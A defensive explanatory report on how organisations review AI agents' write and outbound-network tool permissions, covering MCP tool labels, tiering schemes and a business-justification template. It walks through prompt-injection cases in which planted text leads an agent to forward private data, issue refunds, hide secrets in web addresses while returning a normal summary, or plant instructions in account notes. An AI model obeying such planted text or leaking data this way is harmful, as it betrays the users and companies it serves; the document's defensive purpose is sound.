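# Write and External-Network Permissions for AI Agents: Risk, Business Justification and Egress Review

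## What write access and outside network access let an agent do

An AI agent is a language model that can call functions, known as tools, over several steps to carry out a task. Some tools only look things up, such as the text of a support ticket or a row in a database. A write tool creates, changes, deletes, sends or approves something. An external-network tool causes traffic to a system outside the organisation's control, such as a public website. An agent can do only what its tools allow, so the choice of tools limits the damage it can cause if someone misleads it or it makes a mistake.

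For that reason, an organisation may ask for a business justification before it grants write or external-network access. The justification is a written record of why the task needs the permission, who owns the risk, what limits apply and when the grant ends. The organisation may also carry out an egress review to check where a tool's traffic can actually go. Egress is traffic that leaves one environment for another network.

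### How text becomes a tool call

A language model without tools only produces text. It can list the steps for settling a billing complaint, but the user has to open the calendar, create the ticket and send the email. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user in this arrangement as the model's hands. Tools let software carry out those steps instead. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. When the model outputs a tool name and arguments, the surrounding software (the harness) runs the function instead of displaying the text. The harness then adds the function's result to the conversation, and the model produces its next step from the whole conversation.

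*ClawGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents while they run, expresses the cycle as a formula in which o, the output of the latest call, is appended to H, the conversation so far. The basic design doesn't check o before appending it.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for these exchanges, in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and a client inside the AI application fetches the list and passes on the model's calls. The specification page *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives an example in which a call consists of the name `get_weather` and the location "New York", and the reply is a few lines of text with the temperature and conditions. The standard lets the model discover tools and choose which to call, based on its context and the user's prompts. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads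 of the MCP development kits above 400 million a month, a fourfold rise within the year.

When a model picks a tool, its context holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls as one run of text, although these sources have very different standing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of attacks on the live web, finds that many applications have no reliable way to separate instructions from third-party data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the problem to how models work, in remarks reported in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. It explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far and does not internally distinguish data from commands.

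A sentence on a web page can therefore change which tool the model calls next, much as a sentence from the user can. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The injection is direct when a user types the text in, and indirect when the text arrives through a document, email or tool result. The indirect form matters more for tool permissions because the attacker needs no access to the agent. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it in 2023. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the flaw as a mismatch of authority, because whoever writes a web page has the right to decide what the page contains but not what the agent does.

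*AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on a defence against planted instructions, describes two ways such instructions can misuse an agent's tools. In the first, they add a tool call that the task doesn't need. For example, an assistant sorting a user's inbox reads an email with a hidden line telling it to forward the user's passport number, and forwards it. In the second, the agent calls only the tools the task requires, but with altered arguments. For example, a user asks the agent to publish a summary, and it publishes text the attacker chose instead. Removing tools the task doesn't need prevents the first attack but not the second, which uses a tool the task requires.

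How often such attacks work depends heavily on the model and on how the attacker words the text. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early attacks could be as simple as a command added to a Wikipedia article. Newer models follow these commands less often, and attackers have moved towards social engineering. OpenAI gives the example of an email, reported to it in 2025, that posed as a follow-up to a restructuring meeting and told the assistant it had full authorisation to process employee profiles. The email worked in half of the trials with one user request. In an assessment of its own product, OpenAI also reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses.

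The NCSC treats prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can fully remove. It advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This standard is demanding but useful for setting permissions, because it does not require an estimate of how often prompt injection will succeed.

### Damage and disclosure

A write tool can damage or falsify data, for example by deleting an order, paying a refund that nobody owed or replacing a supplier's bank details. An external-network tool can leak data without changing any records. An organisation with good logs and backups can often restore an altered record, but it cannot recall a copy that has reached someone else's server.

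In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says a tool's risk depends on the data it can access, the state it can modify and whether it can communicate outside established boundaries. In *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock writes that an agent that has read ten thousand records poses a very different risk from one that has modified ten thousand. But reading is the lesser risk only if the agent cannot send the data outside. Silverlock also warns that an agent with a database connection and an outbound path can copy a table to an outside address before controls tuned to human speed react.

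An agent can delete or leak data without an attacker's involvement. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an agent may carry out a harmless request in a way the user never intended. For example, an agent asked to remove a duplicate account might delete the one in use, and an agent asked to look up an error message might paste the whole message, including customer details, into a public search engine. Silverlock cites CI-Work, a benchmark that tests how well agents keep workplace information to the settings where it belongs. In its simulated workflows, the rate of privacy violations ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%, and leakage reached 26.7%. Simulations are only a rough guide to real workplaces, but these rates suggest that accidental disclosure is a serious risk. A filter for malicious text can't catch such mistakes because there is no malicious text to find, whereas withholding a permission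 prevents both the mistakes and the attacks that depend on it.

### Why a read can send data out

An agent can leak private data just by fetching a web page, because the request contains the page's full address and websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can use this. The attacker plants text that tells the agent to open an address on the attacker's site with a piece of private information, such as the user's email address, added to the end. When the agent requests the page, the attacker can read the email address in the server's log, even if the page is blank. Loading an embedded image or previewing a link causes the same kind of request, often without the user seeing it.

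Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, built the whole attack chain on a local test system. They asked an agent to summarise a web page whose title and description, which the software loaded automatically, contained an instruction to make a web request with a secret from the agent's context in the address. The agent often complied and then returned an ordinary summary, so a check on its final answer would have found nothing wrong. They used one small open model and placed the secret in plain view, so the experiment is good evidence that this kind of leak is possible but weak evidence of how often it would happen with a current commercial agent. The security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red had already reported a version of the leak to OpenAI in early 2023 (*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*).

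"Read-only" is thus a statement about what a tool changes. It leaves open what the tool sends, and to whom. Whether a tool reads or writes and whether it stays inside or reaches outside are two separate distinctions, which give four kinds of tool:

| | Internal systems only | External network |
|---|---|---|
| **Read-only** | Look up a customer's account in the company database. Changes nothing; sends nothing outside. | Fetch a public web page. Changes nothing; sends the requested address to the site. |
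| **Write** | Change the delivery address on a customer's account. Can falsify records; sends nothing outside. | Email a document to a supplier. Creates a message and sends its contents outside. |

MCP keeps the distinctions apart too, with one optional label for tools that modify nothing and another for tools that deal with outside entities.

A tool's place in the table depends on how an organisation has set it up, so its name can mislead. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, "external" may mean beyond the corporate network or beyond the local machine, depending on the deployment. An account look-up belongs in the left-hand column if the company runs the MCP server itself. If an outside supplier runs it, each query leaves the company's network, and the supplier's server has its own network connections that the company may not see.

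### A support agent with four tools

Consider a company that gives its support staff an agent. An employee opens a ticket, and the agent summarises the problem and drafts a reply, which only the employee sees until he or she decides to send it. The agent has four tools:

- `read_ticket` returns text written by customers, so anyone who can open a ticket can put words into the agent's context.
- `read_account` returns private data, and its login reaches every customer's account, since any customer may write in.
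- `update_account` changes account details and issues refunds.
- `fetch_url` loads any page on the web, for instance a courier's tracking page.

Suppose an attacker opens a ticket containing a planted instruction, the agent follows it, and the company has added no further limits.

An agent with only `read_ticket` and `read_account` cannot change records or send anything out itself, so the worst outcome is usually a bad draft. The draft may mislead the employee, or it may contain another customer's data, which a hurried employee could then send on. Data can also leak through the program that displays the draft. Willison (2024) described how this can happen in a chat program that previews links. The agent writes a link with private data in the address, and the program sends out that data when it fetches the link to build the preview.

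Adding `update_account` lets the attacker have the agent issue refunds, redirect deliveries or overwrite details on any account that the login can reach. OpenAI compares such an agent to a human support worker. Some customers will certainly try to deceive the worker, so companies have a fixed system cap the refunds the worker can give. The write tool also allows two less obvious attacks. If the agent changes the email address on a victim's account to the attacker's, the company's ordinary software may send order confirmations and password resets there, which would leak private data without any network tool. And if accounts have a notes field, the agent can copy the planted instruction into it, so that `read_account` returns the instruction when another employee opens that account later.

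If the agent instead has `fetch_url` alongside the two read tools, the attack leaves the records correct but leaks their contents. The agent looks up an account, writes the details into a web address and requests it, then does the same for the next account. The employee sees a normal draft. The attacker no longer needs to open a ticket, because any page the agent fetches during normal work can carry the planted text.

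With all four tools, the attacker can steal data and use it to choose what to falsify. Each fetch returns a page into the agent's context, so the attacker's server can answer every batch of account data with a new instruction, such as to refund one customer or change another's address. In principle, this lets the attacker operate the support desk remotely, which is close to the direct access that the NCSC tells designers to assume. Accidents through the same tools are likely to be smaller, such as a refund to the wrong person of the same name or a customer's address typed into the wrong tracking site.

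Two standard measures limit these outcomes. Least privilege means giving a program or person only the access the task requires. For example, `read_account` could return only the account of the customer who wrote the ticket, so an attacker's ticket would yield only the attacker's own data. An allowlist permits only listed destinations or actions, so one that held only the couriers' sites would block a request to the attacker's server. Neither measure comes automatically with the tools. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, notes that many MCP implementations omit authentication, and that those with it often fail to separate the right to read from the rights to create, update and delete. A company that connects such a server just to look things up may also have granted write access.

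### Three views on what should decide the scrutiny

No security team can examine every tool with equal care, and practitioners differ on what should decide how much scrutiny a tool gets.

One view is that the level of review should depend on what the tool itself can do. Reviewers look closely at `update_account` because it writes and at `fetch_url` because it reaches the outside network, but they pass the two reading tools quickly. A reviewer can apply this rule to a single tool without knowing which others the agent will have.

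Another view is that reviewers should judge the combination of tools in a session. `read_account` can do little harm in a session that otherwise has only `read_ticket`, but it can do a great deal if the session also has `fetch_url`. Reviewers would therefore look for sessions that combine private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out, which Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta".

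The remaining view relies mainly on a network boundary outside the model. On this view, some tool call will eventually go wrong, whatever reviewers concluded about the tool, so they should focus on which destinations the environment lets traffic reach. That could address most of the risk from `fetch_url` but much less of the risk from `update_account`, because an agent can issue a false refund without sending anything across the boundary.

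## The case for deciding by what each tool can do

Before any agent calls a tool, a reviewer can read its list of functions, look up what its login is allowed to change and run it in a test environment to see where it connects. The reviewer can then classify the tool by its worst case, which the NCSC tells designers to assume.

Classes also make decisions consistent. If every tool that can change a customer's record is in the same class, the sales and support departments get the same answer about the same tool, and neither can get a lighter review by calling its project urgent. A year later, an auditor can pick a tool from the register and check whether it still fits its class. The auditor would have much less to check if the decision had rested on a reviewer's opinion that an agent "will probably behave".

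Reviewing each tool separately also keeps the workload manageable. Twenty tools need twenty reviews, while reviewing every combination of them would take more than a million. But single-tool reviews miss dangers that arise only when an agent has several tools at once.

### Maryland's three tiers

Maryland's state government has written an unusually exact version of this approach. Bhatt (2026), in *MCP Server Security*, sets out the rules for state employees and contractors who connect AI tools to the state's internal systems. The state's Department of Information Technology issued the guidance in May 2026 and revised it as version 2.0 in September. Staff may connect only to MCP servers on an approved register, and the department's Office of Security Management reviews each server before adding it. The office also assigns each server to one of three tiers:

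| | Which servers belong in it | How a program must prove its identity |
|---|---|---|
| **Tier 1** | Servers that run on the user's own machine, open no network port and make no outbound calls to remote data sources | No requirement |
| **Tier 2** | Remote servers on which every tool has an explicit read-only designation | OAuth preferred; a managed API key allowed on conditions |
| **Tier 3** | Servers with at least one tool that lacks a read-only designation, and all servers that process confidential or restricted data | OAuth, without exception |

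An API key is a fixed string that a program presents to identify itself, and anyone who copies it can use it. Under OAuth, the user signs in and the program receives a token, which usually expires and can be limited to certain actions. Maryland accepts a key in Tier 2 if it belongs to a single user, is kept in an approved secrets store and either works only from listed network addresses or expires within 30 days. The office reconsiders the exception every year and ends it if the vendor has added OAuth.

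A server on an employee's laptop may look local while it fetches files from a cloud service. Maryland bars such a server from Tier 1, even if it does part of its work on the laptop. The office must then assign it a tier based on what the outbound connection can do and what data it carries.

A server with nineteen search tools and one tool that sends messages goes into Tier 3, because a single tool without a read-only designation is enough. Maryland's definition of read-only excludes any power to create, modify, delete, send, approve or export. Including export is sensible, because exporting a table copies data in bulk, even though it changes nothing in the database and many people would call it a read.

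The office may be unable to confirm that a server only reads because the vendor has not labelled its tools, the documentation is incomplete, or testing has not settled the question. Such a server goes into Tier 3 by default, and the agency or vendor that wants a lower tier has to supply the proof. As Bhatt puts it, "Absence of evidence will be treated as a presence of write risk." The requester never chooses the tier, which removes the temptation to describe a tool as more harmless than it is. If a Tier 1 server gains network access or a Tier 2 server gains a tool that is not read-only, the office must vet it again and assign it a new tier before anyone uses the new capability, which it can do only if someone notices the change.

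The tiers differ only in their authentication and logging requirements, with central, tamper-resistant logs for Tiers 2 and 3. A server in any tier must come from a reputable publisher, carry a cryptographic signature, use minimum permissions and meet the state's rules on data handling. Tier 3 therefore means that the server has a stronger login, not that someone has examined the agent's task more closely or will approve each action.

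A stronger login helps against someone using a stolen key, but much less against a misled agent. Bhatt justifies the ban on fixed keys in Tier 3 because a key on a write-capable tool gives no way to tell legitimate use from use an attacker directs. An OAuth token has the same weakness if the agent that properly holds it is following planted instructions. The token can only limit what the agent reaches and for how long.

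The rule may also block tools that agencies need. Bhatt cites a study of 5,200 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. If the servers that Maryland's agencies request are similar, the office will have to refuse most of those that can write, even when an agency has a business need for them. Maryland's guidance is good evidence that a public body can define classes that officials can check, but there are no results yet to show that the classes reduce harm.

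### Labels supplied with the tool

Reviewers can get a first indication of a tool's class from the server itself. Since March 2025, MCP has had four optional labels that a server can attach to each tool. The protocol calls them hints, and a client program can use them to decide how to treat a call:

| Label | What it indicates | Value if missing | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | False | Skip the confirmation prompt if true |
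| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether a client can safely repeat the same call | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside entities | True | Treat the tool's output as untrusted |

By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can write, can destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and connects to external systems. Maryland's rule for unverifiable servers follows the same logic. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, many servers ship without labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. A strict client would interrupt the user before every harmless look-up on an unlabelled server, which gives the client's developer a reason to relax the defaults.

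A bigger weakness is that the server's author writes the labels, and nothing in the protocol checks them against the code. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. An honest author can also mislabel a tool by adding a feature and forgetting to update the label. When developers first proposed the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The developers settled on a compromise in which clients must treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

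The labels are therefore most useful on servers an organisation runs itself, where its staff can compare them with the code. Even there, they only describe a tool and don't restrict what it does. The Model Context Protocol blog recommends network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment) for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

Few people seem to use labels to restrict their agents. When the blog post appeared in early 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by label. The closest equivalent was a read-only mode offered by GitHub, the code-hosting service, which about 17% of users had switched on. That figure is hard to interpret, because the other 83% may have needed write tools or may never have found the setting. But it suggests that classifying tools has limited effect if each user has to apply the classes, which is an argument for a central office like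 Maryland's.

### What lies behind a tool's name

A class based only on a tool's name or description can be wrong even if nobody has lied. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks security risks, uses the term "excessive agency" for the weakness that lets an agent do damage when its model's output is mistaken or manipulated. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces this weakness to three causes.

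The first is excessive functionality. A developer wants an agent to read documents but picks a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them. Or the team tries an extension during development, replaces it with a better one and leaves the old one connected.

Excessive permissions are harder to see because they belong to the login behind the tool. A tool may offer only search but connect to the database with an account that can insert, update and delete rows. Another tool may be meant to read only the current user's files but can reach everyone's because it uses one powerful account for all users. The `read_account` tool in the support example has this fault, since its login can reach every customer's data.

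Excessive autonomy means that the agent can take a high-impact action without any independent check, such as deleting a user's documents with no confirmation.

OWASP illustrates all three with an assistant that summarises a user's email. The extension it uses can also send messages, so a planted instruction can make the assistant forward private mail to an attacker. The developer could prevent this with an extension that only reads mail, with a login that permits only reading, or by making the user press "send" on every message. A reviewer can verify the first two before the assistant goes into use, but the third depends on what the user does each time.

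According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, excessive agency rose from sixth to third in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list, while prompt injection stayed first. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, which OWASP attributes to the effort teams put into stopping it. In its announcement of the new edition, OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who considers excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. His remark supports looking first at what agents can reach, though it is weaker evidence than the incident data would be, because Zenity supports the project and has a commercial interest in the subject.

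OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command or fetches any web address, and to build narrow ones. Narrow tools are easier to assign to a class. The company in the support example could replace `fetch_url` with a tool that accepts a tracking number in a fixed format and returns the courier's delivery status. A reviewer could then state exactly what leaves the company and who receives it, which is impossible for a tool that accepts any address.

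### Classes that software enforces

A class in a register has no effect until software enforces it. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature that does this for agents on GitLab's software-development platform. The feature sorts tools into read tools, which retrieve or display information; write tools, which create or modify resources; and delete tools, which remove them. An administrator can set each tool to run without asking the user, to wait for the user's approval or to stay blocked. The feature hides blocked tools from the agent, so planted text cannot get the agent to call them.

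By default, read tools run without approval, while write and delete tools both wait for it until an administrator changes a setting. A project's administrators can tighten the rules it inherits from the group above it but can't loosen them. If the system that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent receives no tools.

GitLab's documentation lists the default for a tool's category as the last fallback, but it also says that a tool with no rule at any level runs without approval. It isn't clear how both can be true. If a new or unclassified tool can run without approval, GitLab's default is the opposite of Maryland's.

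The categories also omit network access. A tool like `fetch_url` only retrieves information, so it would count as a read tool and run without a prompt, even though it can leak data. An organisation that adopted these three categories unchanged would need another way to control outbound traffic.

### Scores for a whole agent

A scoring framework can account for outside access as well as whether an agent reads or writes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. "Action authority" scores 1 for read-only or advisory work, 2 for creating and modifying content, and 3 for full authority to execute transactions. "System reach" scores 3 if the agent accesses third-party systems or crosses into other domains, and "data egress paths" scores 3 if data can leave by external routes or through several tools.

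The final rating depends mostly on the highest score. An agent is high risk if it scores a 3 on any dimension, or if it is fully autonomous and a human only watches. Otherwise, it is medium risk if it scores a 2 on any dimension and low risk if it scores a 1 on every dimension. Liu and colleagues chose this rule because an average can hide a serious danger among many minor ones. High-risk agents get the strictest controls, such as outside validation and continuous monitoring, and may need board approval.

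Their example of a tool-using agent scores 25 in total, an average of 2.08. It scores 3 for system reach and for data egress paths, and 2 or less on everything else. Those two 3s alone make it high risk. If both had been 2, it would have been rated medium risk, even though it can create and modify content.

These scores are illustrative, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may score the same system differently. Their transaction agent is an example. They define transaction agents by their ability to execute financial or commercial actions, but they give this one a 1 for action authority, the score for read-only or advisory work. It should arguably get a 3 under the rubric's wording, which would move it from medium to high risk.

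Another difficulty is that the rule classes four of the seven example agents as high risk and none as low. Liu and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that early warnings lead developers to build in safeguards. But if most of an organisation's agents are in the top class, a small security team can no longer use the class to decide where to look first.

The schemes also differ on which permission matters more. The table below applies each scheme to two of the support agent's tools, assuming that each tool has its own server and handles no data that would raise its class.

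| | `fetch_url` (reads from outside) | `update_account` (writes inside) |
|---|---|---|
| **Maryland** | Tier 2, if the office confirms that it only reads | Tier 3 |
| **GitLab** | Read: runs without a prompt | Write: waits for approval |
| **ARC** | 3 for system reach and probably for data egress: high risk | At least 2 for action authority, or 3 if a refund counts as a transaction: medium or high risk |

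Two companies could each apply one of these schemes uniformly and still reach different answers about the same tool. Maryland and GitLab treat writing as the serious risk, so a reviewer who relied on either scheme would examine a tool that can falsify records more closely than one that can leak them. ARC's treatment of outside access fits the risk better. An organisation can fix this fault in the Maryland and GitLab classes by giving external access a class of its own.

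### The Five Eyes agencies' stricter advice

In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and government security agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For repetitive work, they suggest also considering other solutions, including dropping processes of little value.

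Taken literally, this would rule out the support agent as the company designed it. The agent would lose `read_account`, because it returns private data, as well as the power to issue refunds. It could then do little more than summarise tickets and draft general replies, which many companies will find too restrictive.

The full text is more flexible than its headline advice. Much of it explains how to control agents that have significant powers, and for high-stakes actions it recommends agreement among several agents plus a human's approval. The agencies also tie their caution to the fact that security practices and standards are still immature. It seems fair to read the low-risk rule as a starting point that an organisation should depart from only if it has good controls.

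ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving an agent the narrowest possible privileges, issuing it credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them, and preventing it from changing its own privileges. They also recommend that the system check authorisation at every request, and one of their scenarios shows why. An organisation lets an agent, much like the one in the support example, sort support tickets and look up accounts, then adds an outside company's scheduling component without a thorough review. The system checks permissions only once, at start-up, so when an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on the earlier approval and calls sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

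The agencies recommend an allowlist of approved tools and versions, with regular checks that each is still secure. They warn that an incomplete or outdated list may give an agent unintended access. They also ask developers to write plain, standard tool descriptions, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive ones. A tool's description can therefore affect how often an agent uses it, even if another tool can do the same things.

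This advice supports registers and allowlists but treats them as insufficient. The agencies point out that fixed permission checks often miss the context in which an agent decides. They recommend classifying actions, which are more specific than tools, by likely impact and reversibility. They name network egress and the deletion of critical records as actions that a human should approve.

### One tool, many possible calls

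The main objection to classifying tools is that the same tool can do something trivial or disastrous, depending on the arguments the model supplies. `update_account` can correct a misspelt street name or refund £5,000. A tool that deletes emails can remove three advertisements or empty the mailbox. If reviewers put the delete tool in the highest-risk class, employees have to approve the removal of three advertisements. If they put it in a lower class, a request to delete everything gets no more scrutiny than a request to delete those three.

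Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, assigns risk to the call instead. The paper is about cost and reliability: it tests when a small model on a local device should pass a step to a stronger model. As part of this, Younesi sorts calls into four tiers by how reversible they are and how much they affect:

- **R0:** reads that change nothing, such as a calendar search.
- **R1:** minor changes that the user can reverse, such as saving a draft email.
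- **R2:** changes that outsiders can see or that affect money or privacy, such as sending that email to an external address.
- **R3:** destructive actions or ones that are hard to reverse, such as permanently deleting a file.

The same tool can fall into different tiers depending on how it is used. Younesi contrasts a narrow read with a bulk export, and a filtered bulk deletion with an unfiltered one.

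Classifying calls keeps most of the advantages of classifying tools. A program between the model and the tool can check the arguments against a fixed rule before the call runs. For example, it could allow refunds up to £20, hold those up to £200 for an employee to review, and refuse anything larger. The company writes the rule in advance and applies it to every agent, and an auditor can run last month's calls through it to check the results.

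It is hard to write a rule that measures the right thing. Younesi's examples put a bulk email deletion with a filter in R3, although the accompanying explanation uses a filter to illustrate a lower-risk call. Both can be right, because filters vary in breadth, and one for "messages older than one day" matches almost everything. A reliable rule would have to count the matching messages before allowing the deletion, so it would need access to the live mailbox. Web requests are even harder to class. By Younesi's description, fetching a page is an R0 call because it changes nothing. To class it properly, a program would have to tell whether the address contains private data, which an attacker may have told the agent to disguise.

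There is also little evidence so far that risk tiers for calls prevent harm. Younesi compared the system with and without risk information on 52 test tasks, keeping the share of steps that went to the stronger model the same. The success rate was 82.7% in both versions. Wrong actions in tier R2 or above made up 3.8% of steps with the information and 5.8% without it, a difference of one step. Younesi draws no conclusion from this and describes the tiers as research annotations, not safety guarantees. The test involved no attackers, so it can't show how the tiers would perform against planted instructions.

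For many tools, a simpler answer is to narrow the tool until its possible calls are similar. The company could split `update_account` into one tool that changes a delivery address and another that refunds an order, and have the payment system refuse any refund above the price paid. Each new tool would then have a class that fits nearly all its calls. The company would have more tools to build and maintain, but the limits would be enforced by ordinary software that reviewers know how to test.

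A reasonable policy is to class each tool by the most harmful call it accepts, much as Maryland classes a server by its least restricted tool, and to write rules for individual calls only where the arguments make a large difference. Such rules work well for refund amounts and bulk deletions but poorly for address changes, because a rule that checks only the call can't distinguish a customer's new home from an attacker's flat. A company that lets an agent change addresses therefore accepts some risk of misdirected parcels, and whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much the support desk needs the agent to make those changes.

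## What a written business justification has to show

The support desk manager probably knows better than anyone how much time the agent would save by issuing refunds and changing addresses. But the manager also wants the tool, and somebody else will lose the money or the parcel if it goes wrong. A written justification lets a person outside the team check the manager's case before the company grants the permission, and again later.

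### A habit from network security

Network administrators were writing such justifications for firewall rules long before anyone connected a language model to a tool. A firewall passes or blocks traffic according to a list of rules, and an attacker might exploit any rule that passes traffic. These lists tend to grow because old rules are left in place. For example, a rule that lets in a supplier's server may remain after the contract ends, because nobody remembers the reason for it and deleting it might break something.

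*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the security control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers connections to outside telecommunications services in control SC-7(4). The organisation must set a traffic policy for each connection and document every exception, including the mission or business need behind it and how long that need will last. It must also review the exceptions at an interval it chooses and remove any that no longer have an explicit need. Control SC-7(5) makes refusal the default for inbound and outbound traffic. A minor release of the catalogue in August 2025 changed neither control.

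Companies that handle payment cards face a more detailed rule. Requirement 1.2.5 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) allows a network service, protocol or port only if the company has identified it, approved it and defined a business need for it. An assessor checks for a list with a justification and an approval for each entry, then inspects the live settings to confirm that nothing else is open. Requirement 1.2.7 adds a review at least every six months, and the company must remove or update any setting that is no longer justified. The council recommends, but does not require, that approvers be independent of the people who manage the configuration. This version was still current in June 2026, according to the security company Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* (2026), though the council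 was by then collecting comments for the next one.

Both rules concern network connections, so they fit `fetch_url` well, but a company has to extend them by analogy to cover `update_account`. The analogy seems sound, because a write permission is just as easy to grant and forget as an opening in a firewall.

Official versions for agents are still in development. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the catalogue to AI, which federal agencies must call "super intelligence" under an order of September 2026. Its proposed use cases include single agents and groups of agents, but the only draft available in October 2026 covered predictive AI. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles Securing the Use of AI in Payment Environments* applies two existing rules to AI systems, namely that they should have only the privileges and only the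 data their job requires. The council published further guidance in October 2026, but it is voluntary, and the standard prevails where the two differ, according to *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments* (2026).

### What each field is for

NIST and the PCI council both ask for a stated need, and between them they also ask for an approval and a duration. The justification for an agent's write tool should record more, because the agent decides when to call the tool and what arguments to pass. Ten fields cover most of what a reviewer needs to know.

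The *task* should be narrow enough that someone can tell whether the agent is doing it, such as "refund late parcels" rather than "customer support", which describes a department. The *exact actions* are the operations the task needs, with their limits, and the company should switch off any operation not listed. The *data touched* includes what the tool returns to the agent as well as what it changes. A reviewer should check this entry against what the tool's login can access.

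The requester then has to explain why a read-only or draft-only version would not be enough. In a draft-only version, the agent prepares the change and an employee enters it, so a person has a chance to catch a change caused by a planted instruction. This field probably changes more requests than any other, because people tend to request a tool with all its default permissions and don't notice that they need only some of them until they have to justify the write access.

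For *reversibility*, the requester should state who could undo a wrong action, how long it would take and what harm would remain. An administrator can restore an overwritten address in minutes, but a parcel may already have gone to the wrong one. The *worst credible outcome* should be quantified where possible, for example as a sum of money or a number of accounts. The requester should assume, as the NCSC advises, that an attacker is directing the tool. A loss counts as credible, even if it seems unlikely, unless some other system would block it.

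The *accountable owner* is a named person who can accept the loss and switch the tool off. NIST counts accepting a risk as a legitimate response, given an appropriate justification, but the acceptance means little unless it comes from somebody with the authority to give it. A team's name is a poor entry because the team may outlast everyone who understood the decision. The owner shouldn't also be the approver, since the owner usually wants the tool.

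*Compensating limits* reduce the harm that the permission could still do. Requirement 2.2.5 of the PCI standard, which covers services with known security weaknesses, is a useful model. A company that keeps such a service has to document a business justification and add security features to reduce the risk. The business need explains why the company is taking the risk, but it doesn't make the service safer.

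The last two fields are the *expiry* and the *conditions for re-review*. A grant with an end date lapses unless the person who wants it asks for it again. Without a date, a reviewer has to look for permissions that nobody uses. Some changes should trigger a review before the expiry date, such as a login with broader access or another tool in the same session.

### A complete record for `update_account`

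Suppose the support desk asks for the whole of `update_account`, and the reviewer agrees to part of it. The record might look like this, with invented names and figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Task** | Refund customers whose parcels arrived late or damaged, after an employee has opened the ticket. |
| **Exact actions** | Refund an order to the card that paid for it. The agent issues refunds of up to £20 itself. An employee approves anything from there to £200. The tool refuses larger refunds and can make no other change to an account. |
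| **Data touched** | Reads the order numbers, prices and refund history of the customer who wrote the ticket. Writes a refund entry. Never returns card numbers. |
| **Why a draft will not do** | The desk issues about 200 refunds of £20 or less a week. Copying each one from a draft takes about three minutes, or ten hours a week in total. |
| **Reversibility** | Poor. The company can't count on getting the money back once it reaches the customer's card. |
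| **Worst credible outcome** | An attacker directs the agent, which pays out the full daily limit of £500 before anyone notices. Employees may also approve false refunds of up to £200 each. |
| **Accountable owner** | Helen Marsh, head of customer support. The approver is Daniel Reid, financial controller, who does not administer the tool. |
| **Compensating limits** | The payment system caps each refund, allows one per order and stops unapproved refunds at £500 per working day. The ticket software supplies the customer's identity, so the model can't choose another account. The tool's login can only read orders and issue refunds. Finance checks the log each morning before the desk opens, and the tool is off while the desk is closed. |
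| **Expiry** | 31 January 2027, 90 days after approval. The login stops working on that date. |
| **Conditions for re-review** | Anyone changes the tool's description, arguments or login, adds a tool to the agent, replaces the model or asks for a higher limit. Unapproved refunds reach the daily limit twice in a month. |

The desk had also asked to let the agent change delivery addresses. It gets about 30 such requests a week, and an employee can enter each one from a draft in a minute, so write access would save about half an hour a week. That saving is too small to justify the risk of sending parcels to an attacker's address, so the reviewer leaves address changes as drafts. The reviewer also denies write access to the account's email address and notes field, because an attacker could use it to steal password resets or plant notes.

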